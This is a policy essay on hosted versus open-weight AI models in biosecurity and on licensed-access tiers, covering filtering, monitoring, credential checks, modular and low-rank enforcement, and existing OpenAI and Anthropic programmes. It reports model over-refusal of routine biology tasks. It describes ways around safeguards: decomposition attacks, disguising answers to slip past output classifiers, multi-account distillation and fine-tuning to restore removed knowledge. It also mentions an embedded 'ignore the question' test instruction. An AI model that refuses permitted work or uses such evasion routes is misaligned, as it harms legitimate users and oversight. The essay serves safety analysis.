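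The gap matters only for abilities that open models don't yet have. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 capable of significantly helping well-resourced attackers. If open-weight models trail by six months in biology too, one could reach that level around the end of the year. Hosted safeguards would then have delayed access to that capability by about six months, which is useful if governments and laboratories use the time to work on defences.

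After that, what a refusal achieves depends on how many people switch. Let s be the share of refused users who move to an open model, and q their chance of success with it as a fraction of their chance with the hosted model. If everyone else gives up, the share of successes that the refusal prevents is:

prevented = 1 − s × q

If 30% of people switch to a model that is half as useful, refusing prevents 85% of the successes. If 90% switch to one nine-tenths as useful, it prevents only 19%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured what share of people who intend serious harm would switch. The first of Anthropic's five cases suggests the share is high for professionals who have someone to arrange the switch, but it may be much lower for impulsive teenagers.

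Hosted models can also help open ones catch up. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and reports that Alibaba used such exchanges to train Qwen, a family that includes many open-weight models. Shevlane had suggested limiting how often each user could query a model, but using many accounts can get around such limits, and Anthropic counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts in this campaign. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the collected answers contain little biology, and the safeguards aren't passed on with them. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in how this is seen, but the risk doesn't depend on which company did the copying.

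### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can make an open-weight model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They filtered the training text by searching for suspicious terms, then using a second program to classify the documents that contained them. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

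O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, equivalent to more than 2,000 full-length books. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

A model whose training data was filtered to remove dangerous information could still use that information if it appeared in a prompt or search results. Filtering stops the model from recalling the information but leaves most of its ability to explain, combine and adapt what it is given. This makes the information somewhat harder to find, but someone who already has the right papers can still get help understanding them. A much larger model might also infer some of the missing information from related science left in its training data.

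Later tests of filtering training data gave weaker results. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's score above chance. Black and colleagues (2025) studied Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, whose developers had left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. They restored some of the ability the developers had tried to prevent by training the model further on a modest set of the missing sequences.

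Filtering therefore seems to work better when the missing knowledge is spread through a large literature than when it fits in a compact public database. This helps explain why more than 100 researchers want controls on the data itself. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), they endorsed a plan to govern certain infectious-disease data the way hospitals handle sensitive health records, since nobody can recall the data after its release. The main drawback, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), is that restricting public data could slow science.

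### Readers under observation

Librarians promise not to monitor what people read, but the provider of a hosted model has to monitor conversations if it wants to notice a dangerous plan. These conversations can be far more revealing than a borrowing record. For example, someone who asks a model about a poison may explain that they are worried about a child who swallowed something.

Being watched can change what honest people are willing to read. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles had fallen by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and most of the people who stopped were presumably harmless.

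Shevlane leaves user privacy as an open question but thinks monitoring can respect it. A sniffer dog, for example, signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. An automatic filter can work similarly if employees read only the conversations it flags.

Most flagged conversations will still belong to innocent people, because so few users plan serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people out of 100 million are planning an attack. A filter that flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else will flag 90 planners and about 10,000 other people, so more than 99% of the flagged users would be innocent. This is a strong argument for having trained people review alerts before any are sent to the police.

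A provider can instead promise not to keep conversations at all, as some do for business customers such as hospitals and law firms. Anthropic's first case shows the drawback of this. Its report also shows that users can't always tell who can read their conversations. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's own. Some of the requests contained confidential material, which Anthropic could now read even though the users had never dealt with it.

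### Who decides what a model may explain

Publishers make mistakes about what to print, but an author whom one publisher rejects can usually try another. If most people get their explanations from three or four models, a few companies' policies could decide which technical subjects an ordinary person can learn about.

Shevlane takes this objection seriously and gives two replies. First, governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as governments ban the sale of alcohol to children but leave shops to check ages. Second, releasing a model to everyone doesn't distribute power in the usual sense, because users become free to use the model as they like but gain no say over how others use it.

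The second reply is correct but doesn't answer the whole objection. Someone who wants to understand a subject cares about the freedom to ask, and may not care about governing other users. The first reply is more persuasive, but it depends on governments setting good rules. The order to withdraw Fable 5 shows that officials can use the same central point of control, and a government that wanted to suppress a political subject could use it too. *Five Things* doesn't suggest that such suppression was the aim in June.

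Access can also favor those who are already privileged. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) supports structured access for outside researchers but raises the question of how to keep it from entrenching inequalities between institutions. A famous university can negotiate with an AI company more easily than a small clinic can.

Having several companies reduces this power, but it also gives a dangerous user more chances. Suppose each of five providers mistakenly answers 5% of dangerous requests and refuses 40% of routine ones. If their errors are independent, someone who tries all five has about a 23% chance of getting a dangerous answer, up from 5% with one provider. But an honest user's chance of being refused by all five falls from 40% to about 1%. In practice, different companies' filters often react to the same words, so their errors aren't independent and both changes would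 be smaller.

Competition may also weaken safeguards, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's biological-weapons filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A rival could save that money by leaving out such filters, and it would gain some of the users Anthropic refused.

Every provider's safeguards fail at times, and if a model has hundreds of millions of users, any of them can exploit a failure until someone fixes it.

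Central hosting lowers risk when the model can give dangerous help that is hard to get elsewhere, and the company looks for misuse and acts on what it finds. It probably does most to reduce the risk from novices, who are less likely to find another source and more likely to reveal their plans. Central hosting raises risk when the company offers powerful help to everyone but weakens its safeguards to keep customers, or when scientists and doctors come to depend on a service that refuses them in an emergency. It can also do harm once open models can give the same help, because strict refusals then push the people most worth watching towards models that nobody monitors.

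## The parts of a licensed-user tier

A provider that can answer one person and refuse another needs a reason to treat them differently, and there often isn't one in the request. Suppose someone asks a model how to age a replacement dial so that it matches a 1950s watch. The same question could come from a restorer who wants the dial to suit the watch's scratched old case or a forger who wants to sell the watch as untouched, and the same answer would help either of them.

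### Grey-zone requests

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) calls a question a grey-zone request if its harmfulness depends on who asks and why. The paper's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, but the answer could also interest someone who intends harm.

A provider that judges requests only by their wording can't tell a watch restorer from a forger who asks the same question about dials, so it must either fail the restorer or help the forger. Answering also leaves the provider open to a decomposition attack, in which someone splits an obviously harmful request into ordinary-looking questions. For example, a model that refuses to help fake a watch may still explain dials, period lettering and old screws one at a time.

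The model can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but anybody can claim to be a restorer. Models also respond to such claims unreliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) describes a test that keeps the task the same and changes only the stated purpose, from harmless to ambiguous to malicious. Small changes in the wording of ambiguous requests often changed how the models behaved. An honest user can therefore be refused because of how they phrased a request, and a dishonest user can keep rephrasing to try to get an answer.

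Making a model harder to trick wouldn't solve this, because the forger who asks about the dial hasn't tricked it. The provider lacks a fact about the person and has to get it from outside the chat.

### A refusal with a way through

Wybitul borrows the remedy from access control, the method computer systems use to decide who may open which file. The provider refuses grey-zone requests by default but lets people unlock particular categories by proving something about themselves. A complete tier needs at least seven parts:

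| Part | What it could look like for the watch dial |
|---|---|
| Category | Methods for making new parts look old |
| Credential | Membership of a restorers' guild |
| Detection | A program flags any answer that explains how to age a dial |
| Response | The model names the missing credential and offers general advice on dials |
| Log | The provider records who received the answer |
| Revocation | The guild expels a member, and the provider ends that person's access |
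| Appeal | A self-taught restorer asks a human reviewer to reconsider a refusal |

In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, anyone can access basic knowledge. Users must verify their identity to get protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and must hold a biosafety certificate to get answers about viral surface proteins. These lines are hard to draw. For example, immunology students learn about viral surface proteins from ordinary textbooks, but few hold a biosafety certificate.

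The response can depend on the detection program's confidence. If the program rates an answer as very likely to fall in a closed category, the model refuses and tells the user which credential would unlock the answer. If the rating is uncertain, the provider can let the model write the answer but record more detail than usual and review the text before the user sees it. The provider could tighten limits after repeated attempts.

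The case for a tier is strongest where models already refuse too much. Wybitul argues that a provider could ask for credentials only when it would otherwise have refused. An honest user could accept the refusal or complete the check and get an answer. Many scientists could benefit from that option, since Wintermute and colleagues found that some systems refused most of the study's routine biology tasks.

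Wybitul calls the change a strict improvement, which is a little too generous. A refusal stops everyone, while a check lets in anyone who can pass it, so safety stays the same only if almost nobody dangerous can pass. Providers might also refuse more questions once they can send users to a check. A question that any student can ask today could then require a certificate, because the provider no longer sees the refusal as final.

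Using a tier to stop decomposition attacks is more burdensome, because the provider has to restrict answers that people now get freely. Wybitul estimated that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. By comparison, one existing set of safety filters wrongly refuses around 0.5%.

The 0.85% figure comes from a dataset of a million anonymised conversations with Claude, sorted by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained terms such as "virus", "immune" or "neuro". Some of those terms also match biology unrelated to pathogens, which inflates the estimate, but the search would miss a pathogen question in a conversation labelled as homework help, which lowers it. The figure is also an average across users. Most would never notice the check, while a virologist might meet it every day until verified.

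Checking identity is cheap. Wybitul puts the one-off cost at under $2 a user, although the price list the paper cites starts at $2. At $2 each, verifying ten million people would cost $20 million. Wybitul expects such a check mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators, since a passport doesn't show what someone plans to do.

### Sorting the content

Wybitul leaves the categories to specialists, who would divide broad subjects into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often people use each piece for harmless or harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it lists both weapons and the chemicals used to make them. But some harmful knowledge may be harder to divide this way, because honest work may need every piece.

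SecureBio's *BioTIER*, from July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to sort questions this way. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions and divided them into three sets:

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance, such as getting round biosecurity checks | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
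| Related biology, including basic facts about dangerous subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Only the middle set belongs in a licensed tier. For the most dangerous set, SecureBio recommends leaving the material out of training data and refusing everyone except the researchers who test whether those measures work. This sensibly corrects Wybitul's ladder, which gives users with a good enough certificate access to the highest category. No realistic certificate is good enough if a single wrongly approved user could cause a catastrophe.

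SecureBio asked each of 52 models the questions ten times. Refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) to 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Most models answered more than 98% of the open set, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistaken refusals clustered around harmless questions on risky subjects. Most models also answered every question on the same dangerous theme, which SecureBio doesn't name.

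These scores measure how models treat the general public. No model in the test was told that the user was a verified scientist, so a high score doesn't show that a tier would work. A model that refused every question in both restricted sets would refuse 398 questions, including 149 (37%) that SecureBio thinks a verified scientist should be able to ask. A tier could restore researchers' access to answers to those 149.

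A tier also does little if people can get the same answers without a licence. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions often enough to count as answered under SecureBio's rule, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio scored whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was correct, so the figures overstate how much reliable help is available.

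*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data, rather than questions, into levels based on what an AI model could learn from the data. The controls become stricter at each level.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
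| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave | Verified identity and a physical security key |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people behave | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance and the closest supervision |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They send their program to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. The scientists never receive a copy of the data. OpenSAFELY in England already works this way for health records. For the most hazardous data, the operators would also stop scientists from taking away the parameters of any model they had trained, since those could let people use the dangerous ability outside the secure environment. Nobody has yet shown that such environments can handle very large AI training runs.

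At the top level, SecureBio would close its most dangerous category to almost everyone, while Bloomfield and colleagues would let approved scientists use even level 4 data. Both positions make sense, because data on a dangerous variant can help people design a vaccine, while few honest projects need advice on evading a biosecurity check. A provider could combine the schemes by grading answers as SecureBio does and applying the controls from the data levels. But one of those controls, having staff check every result that leaves the research environment, is feasible with a few hundred users and not with a popular chatbot's, so it suits only a small upper tier.

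Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses that need testing. They assume that data about how a virus behaves reveals more than its genetic sequence alone, but several models already make useful predictions from sequences. They would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because fast sharing could save many lives. A tier for answers needs a similar exception, because doctors facing a new outbreak will ask the questions that the filters normally block, and some won't have the right certificate.

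### What a credential can establish

Each credential gives only limited information about a user. An identity check establishes their name, a university address suggests they work there, and a biosafety certificate shows that they completed the training. A provider can combine credentials and ask for more as the risk rises. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends this for specialised biology software.

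*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out a fuller procedure for people who defend computer networks. An organisation would apply for access, explain what it wanted to do and name the staff involved. The developer could confirm that the organisation legally exists, examine its internal controls and run background checks on the named staff. Access would either end when the job was done or expire unless the organisation renewed it. Users would log in with a physical security key, and for the riskiest models they might have to work at a secured terminal in a controlled building.

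Vetting applicants has the same problem as flagging conversations, because almost everyone it checks is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them mean harm. Vetting that rejects 9 of those 10, along with 5% of everyone else, would reject about 500 honest applicants.

| Invented case | Mean harm | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 10 | 9,990 |
| Rejected | 9 | about 500 |
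| Admitted | 1 | about 9,490 |

The check works well by most standards. One applicant in 1,000 means harm, compared with about one admitted user in 9,500. But about 98% of the people it rejects are honest, so a rejection is very weak evidence that an applicant means harm. The provider has also licensed one dangerous person and turned away 500 honest people who may need the answers for their work.

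Whether that is a good trade depends on what the licence unlocks. One mistake in 10,000 applications is acceptable if the worst a forger can do is sell a few fake watches. But the provider should keep answers out of the tier altogether if they could enable one person to start an epidemic.

Dangerous applicants can also try several providers. If each applicant has a 10% chance of passing any one provider's check and applies to five providers with independent checks, the chance of getting in somewhere is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. About four of the ten would then succeed instead of one. Sharing lists of rejected applicants would lower that figure, but an honest person wrongly rejected by one provider might then lose access everywhere.

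The arithmetic leaves out the people who never apply. Someone planning a crime may not want to hand over a passport, so the check could deter more people than it catches. Others may borrow a colleague's account, which vetting applicants cannot prevent.

### Ways to enforce the boundary

Once a provider has chosen its categories and credentials, it needs a way to keep unlicensed users out. There are four main candidates.

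| Method | What stops an unlicensed user | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | The public model never learned the material | Each version needs its own training run |
| Output classifiers | Another program blocks the answer | The model still holds the knowledge |
| Removable modules | The provider switches off the part that holds the knowledge | Nobody has tested them in a large commercial model |
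| Least-privilege models | The provider restricts the model's internal calculations | Tests cover only small models |

Separate models give the firmest boundary, because no prompt can extract what a model never learned. But a provider with dozens of categories might need dozens of models, and training even one large model is very expensive.

Providers already filter a model's answers with output classifiers, which they could adapt to look up the user's credentials before blocking anything. These classifiers have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they check. An attacker can disguise an answer in a form that the model can handle but the classifier misses.

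Safeguards can also block too much. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) reports a test of safeguards on AI assistants for biologists. The provider's own safeguards separated dangerous requests from similar harmless ones, but extra checks added afterwards made no difference in one round and slightly worsened the separation in the other. The results couldn't rule out a burden on as many as 51.8% of the harmless requests in one round and 40.9% in the other, so the study couldn't confirm that the system gave properly calibrated selective access.

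Wybitul's more ambitious idea was a single model with a removable expert module for each sensitive subject. To answer a virology question, the model would have to activate its virology module, which would trigger a check of the user's credentials. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid the check would also lose the virology knowledge. Wybitul described the idea in 2025 as entirely theoretical.

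A year later Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built and tested a similar design. Each layer of their model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the text passes through the core and the virology module. The training program always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so the specialist knowledge tends to collect in the module. For any input x, the layer's output is:

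output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the user may access that subject and 0 if not. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations. The provider sets these values for each user in advance, so it doesn't have to classify every answer, but somebody has to label the training data first.

The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as training a separate model without that subject, but training five separate versions took five times as much computing.

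Switching off a module leaves the model with some ability to predict text on that module's topic. In an earlier test on children's stories, a model without the module for one topic predicted stories on that topic about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. For a separately trained model that had never seen the topic, the equivalent figure was 65%. Much of predicting a story depends on knowing English, which remains when a module is removed. The gap between open and closed subjects widened in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters.

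The modules were most useful when labels were missing, which matters because nobody could accurately label everything on the internet. With only half the data labelled, a model trained with the labelled material filtered out scored 0.85 on the closed subjects, where 1 means no loss of ability, while the model with modules scored 0.60. Once a module begins to specialise, it seems to absorb similar unlabelled text too.

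Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the missing subjects by further training, and the modules resisted this about as well as filtering did. But their test used only about half a million tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 300 million. The test also measured how well the model predicted text, not whether it could help anyone with a task, and it didn't cover the effects of later training the model to hold conversations. Overlapping knowledge remains a problem for any method of this kind, since a model without virology might give a parent a worse answer about measles.

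### Least-privilege models

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security: give each user or program only the access it needs for the task. *No More, No Less* applies it to the calculations inside a language model. The process has three steps:

1. **Signal.** The system collects information about the request. This could include the user's role or credentials as well as the prompt.
2. **Allocation.** A rule turns that information into a number, g, which sets how much of the model the request may use.
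3. **Enforcement.** The system restricts the model's matrices to rank g while it produces the answer.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a language model uses many large ones to turn one list of numbers into another. The rank of a matrix is, roughly, how many independent patterns it can pass on. The method rewrites each chosen matrix W as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the first g of them:

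W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row, and multiplying them gives a grid with a single pattern. If the full matrix has 2,048 patterns, setting g to 128 keeps about 6% of them. A higher setting keeps every pattern that a lower one keeps, and the provider can raise g again for the next request because lowering it doesn't change the stored parameters.

Reducing an ordinary model's rank this way ruins its performance, so the researchers trained their models further, adjusting them at each step to work better at both full rank and one randomly chosen lower rank. After that, performance declined gradually as the rank fell.

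Tests of the idea used models with roughly half a billion to one billion parameters and simple puzzles, such as finding a short string of letters inside a longer one. On that puzzle, Pythia-1B got almost everything right at full rank and 76% right at the lowest. One allocation rule started at the lowest rank and raised it whenever the model was uncertain. It reached 89% accuracy while using an average of 14% of the full rank.

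Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 97% on the same puzzle at the lowest rank. A low rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has lost an ability, so a provider would have to test each model and subject separately.

In the experiment more relevant to licensing, the researchers tried to suppress whole subjects. They searched a small version of the Qwen model for places where a lower rank would reduce its chemistry scores but not its scores in other subjects. Some combinations suppressed chemistry, and others suppressed both chemistry and biology, with little effect on the subjects the researchers wanted to protect. The scores came from exam questions, so they don't show whether the restricted model could still help with practical chemistry.

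The researchers also tested whether a lower rank removes an ability or only hides it. They gave Pythia-1B a puzzle about matching brackets, along with an instruction to ignore the question and write a poem about the moon. At high rank the model didn't give the answer, but a simple program could still work it out from the model's internal activity. At very low rank that program did little better than guessing, and so did the model when asked normally. The ability seems to have gone, whereas a refusal would leave it in place. But this was one puzzle in one small model, and the researchers acknowledge that clever prompts or further training might recover suppressed abilities.

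None of these experiments involved a licence. The allocation rules used only the prompt and the model's uncertainty, not the user's identity. Raising the rank for difficult requests could be dangerous, because a hard question about a weapon would get more of the model's ability than an easy one. A licensed tier would need a ceiling based on the user's credentials, and any automatic increase would have to stay below it. For now, a provider opening a tier would probably have to rely on output classifiers, then move to modules or restricted ranks if those are shown to work in larger models.

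### Logs, revocation and appeals

If something goes wrong, a log lets a provider find out who received an answer. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which show whether anyone has altered the record. They also suggest looking for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country or heavy use in the week before someone leaves a job. A provider can spot these patterns without reading what the user asked.

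The log is also a risk because it links users' verified names to their sensitive questions, which makes a leak far more damaging than one from an anonymous service. Wybitul recommends clear privacy rules and auditing tools that protect users' identities, but investigators can't use a log that never identifies anyone. A provider could store names separately from questions and require two employees to approve any request to match them.

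Revocation is easier if access expires on its own. A scientist who changes jobs may forget to tell the provider, and the old employer may not know that the licence exists. With yearly renewal, the scientist keeps the outdated access for at most a year. Renewal takes time, so it makes sense to ask for it more often in riskier categories.

For appeals, Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who can't obtain the usual certificate. That would help a researcher in a country that doesn't issue one, but not somebody whose valid application the provider wrongly rejected. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and a neutral body to hear appeals. They point to the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees decide who may use people's genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and challenging a decision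 is difficult or impossible.

In the invented example, appeals would help many honest applicants but could also let in someone dangerous. Suppose all 509 rejected applicants appeal, and the reviewers readmit 90% of the honest ones but also one of the nine who mean harm. The number of honest people turned away falls from about 500 to 50, while the number of dangerous people with a licence rises from one to two. At an hour each, the appeals would take one reviewer about 13 weeks, which a large company could easily afford. The second dangerous user is a better reason for caution than cost, and the provider could reduce that risk by giving people who win an appeal narrower access at first.

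### Who should set the tiers

Each provider now decides for itself who gets access. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that regulators have no binding system for verifying who gets access to models and that cloud companies check their customers inconsistently. NTI wants criteria that are "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied", but in early 2026 it was still planning to define its own risk tiers.

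Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general scheme with three tiers. Systems for learning would have limited abilities, and anyone could use them, even anonymously. More capable systems for research and development would require registration and, as their abilities grew, identity checks and monitoring. The most capable systems would be available only to vetted organisations, and all use would be recorded.

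An assessor would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and a combined measure of its purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

This rule stops a developer from offsetting a dangerous ability with good scores elsewhere, but it can give odd results. An agent that spent weeks buying watch parts without supervision could fall into the strictest tier because of its autonomy, even if it had no dangerous information to give.

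A larger problem is that MAIAM sorts whole systems, while Wybitul and SecureBio sort answers. MAIAM would close the best models to the public, including the many people who use them for homework and letters. Sorting by answer could leave those uses alone and require a credential check only for a small part of biology. MAIAM's approach is better suited to open-weight models, because a developer can't check credentials for each answer once people have downloaded the model.

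Toh and Jain consider three options for who should assign tiers. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Governments have authority but move slowly and tend to use crude measures, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, with an international organisation to publish common standards. They acknowledge that some developers would release powerful models anyway and that restricting access concentrates power.

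Bloomfield and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for pathogen data and propose an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics. They think the people who enforce the rules should be neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them. They also want the rules to cover private companies, because many earlier US research rules applied only to government-funded scientists. The board would write clear rules, scientists would classify their own projects, and local committees would check those classifications by a fixed deadline.

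An independent body is best suited to define the categories, choose acceptable credentials and hear appeals. A provider has commercial reasons to be too lenient with paying customers or too strict with small ones, and a government might be tempted to add political subjects to the categories. Providers would still have to run the checks, since only they can see the requests.

The body would also have to keep testing. When SecureBio repeated its test on four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted questions rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed about the same. If the body inspected a provider's tier only once a year, it could easily approve a boundary that had moved by the following month.

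## Licensed access in practice and the objections to it

OpenAI and Anthropic run access tiers for biology and cybersecurity. Each company sets its own rules, decides who qualifies and can end anyone's access, although the US government takes part in some of Anthropic's decisions.

| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity, employer, authority to apply, research purpose | Biology work on its general models |
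| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations worldwide | Public benefit, oversight, security | A specialised life sciences model |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of biodefence tools | The announcement lists no criteria | GPT-Rosalind, at OpenAI's expense |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations, and individuals at the lowest tier | Identity or business registration, plus professional evidence at higher tiers | Fewer blocks on security work |
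| Anthropic, life sciences | Life sciences professionals | The announcements list no criteria | Mythos models with looser biology safeguards |

### OpenAI's biology programmes

An organisation that wants to use OpenAI's general models for biology applies through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The applicant has to prove who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply on their employer's behalf. The research also has to fit the employer's mission.

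Approved customers are bound by a contract, which they breach if they make a false statement on the form or fail to report a change. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse of the access. The form also asks applicants to confirm that they have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion, without a refund.

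The form doesn't specify which answers become available after approval. OpenAI is a little clearer about its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. The program's models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse to help with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

GPT-Rosalind is a separate model trained for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company launched it in April for business customers in the United States and opened it to organisations worldwide in September. Eligible organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment.

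GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of 11 tasks in a test of practical research work, so the licence gave users an advantage on only some tasks. OpenAI restricts access to the specialised model's reasoning, but it also released a free plugin that connects its general models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools, which makes the public data easier for everyone to use.

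OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for developers who build defences such as outbreak detection and screening of DNA orders. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops software to help laboratories spot dangerous orders. OpenAI also gives access to selected American and allied government bodies. The developers' programme is open to "qualified applicants globally", but the announcement doesn't explain who qualifies.

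None of these four documents gives the number of applicants or the share OpenAI rejects, and none describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the checks are strict or mostly turn away people with poor paperwork.

### Anthropic's two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, and approved users can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards.

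The difference between Mythos and Fable is small for most work. On a test of scientific computing tasks, the newer Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But an average doesn't show that the safeguards affect some fields more than others. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to pass life-science research questions to its weaker Opus models, so the safeguards may affect a drug researcher all day but never a historian.

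The most detailed public rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. In this table, a red team is a group that attacks a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Intended users | Main evidence | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security staff and independent researchers | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | No default limit | Two days |
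| Red Team | Professional red teams | Certifications, accreditation or past reports, and background checks on staff | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Teams that test systems such as power grids | Proof of permission to test them | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews every top-tier application with the US government. In all three tiers, it prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, though some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention.

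Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, limits the looser safeguards to the uses described in the application. Approved users may still get refusals for permitted work, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic's page doesn't describe an independent appeal or give acceptance rates.

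OpenAI also has a cybersecurity programme. Liu, a participant, describes it as similar to Anthropic's in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic's life sciences programme is harder to assess because the company's announcements don't list what a scientist has to prove to get access. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, and at first only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. It now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists and keeps their data for 30 days by default.

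### The November pause

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced two delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed AI laws and described steps the company had already taken. In one passage, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

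According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the training delay doesn't affect the current models. The public can still use Fable 5.2, and in early December the cybersecurity programme was still offering Mythos 5.2 to approved users.

Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture work at Anthropic as outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to its models.

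Because the pause covers only general release, Anthropic could still give a new model to approved customers first, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. That would make some sense for safety, since a filter too weak for release to hundreds of millions of strangers might be adequate for a few hundred people whose names and employers the company knows. But it would also make licensed access more valuable while everyone else waited.

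### What the law requires

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to identify their users. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but largely lets them choose how. The act's voluntary code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one option.

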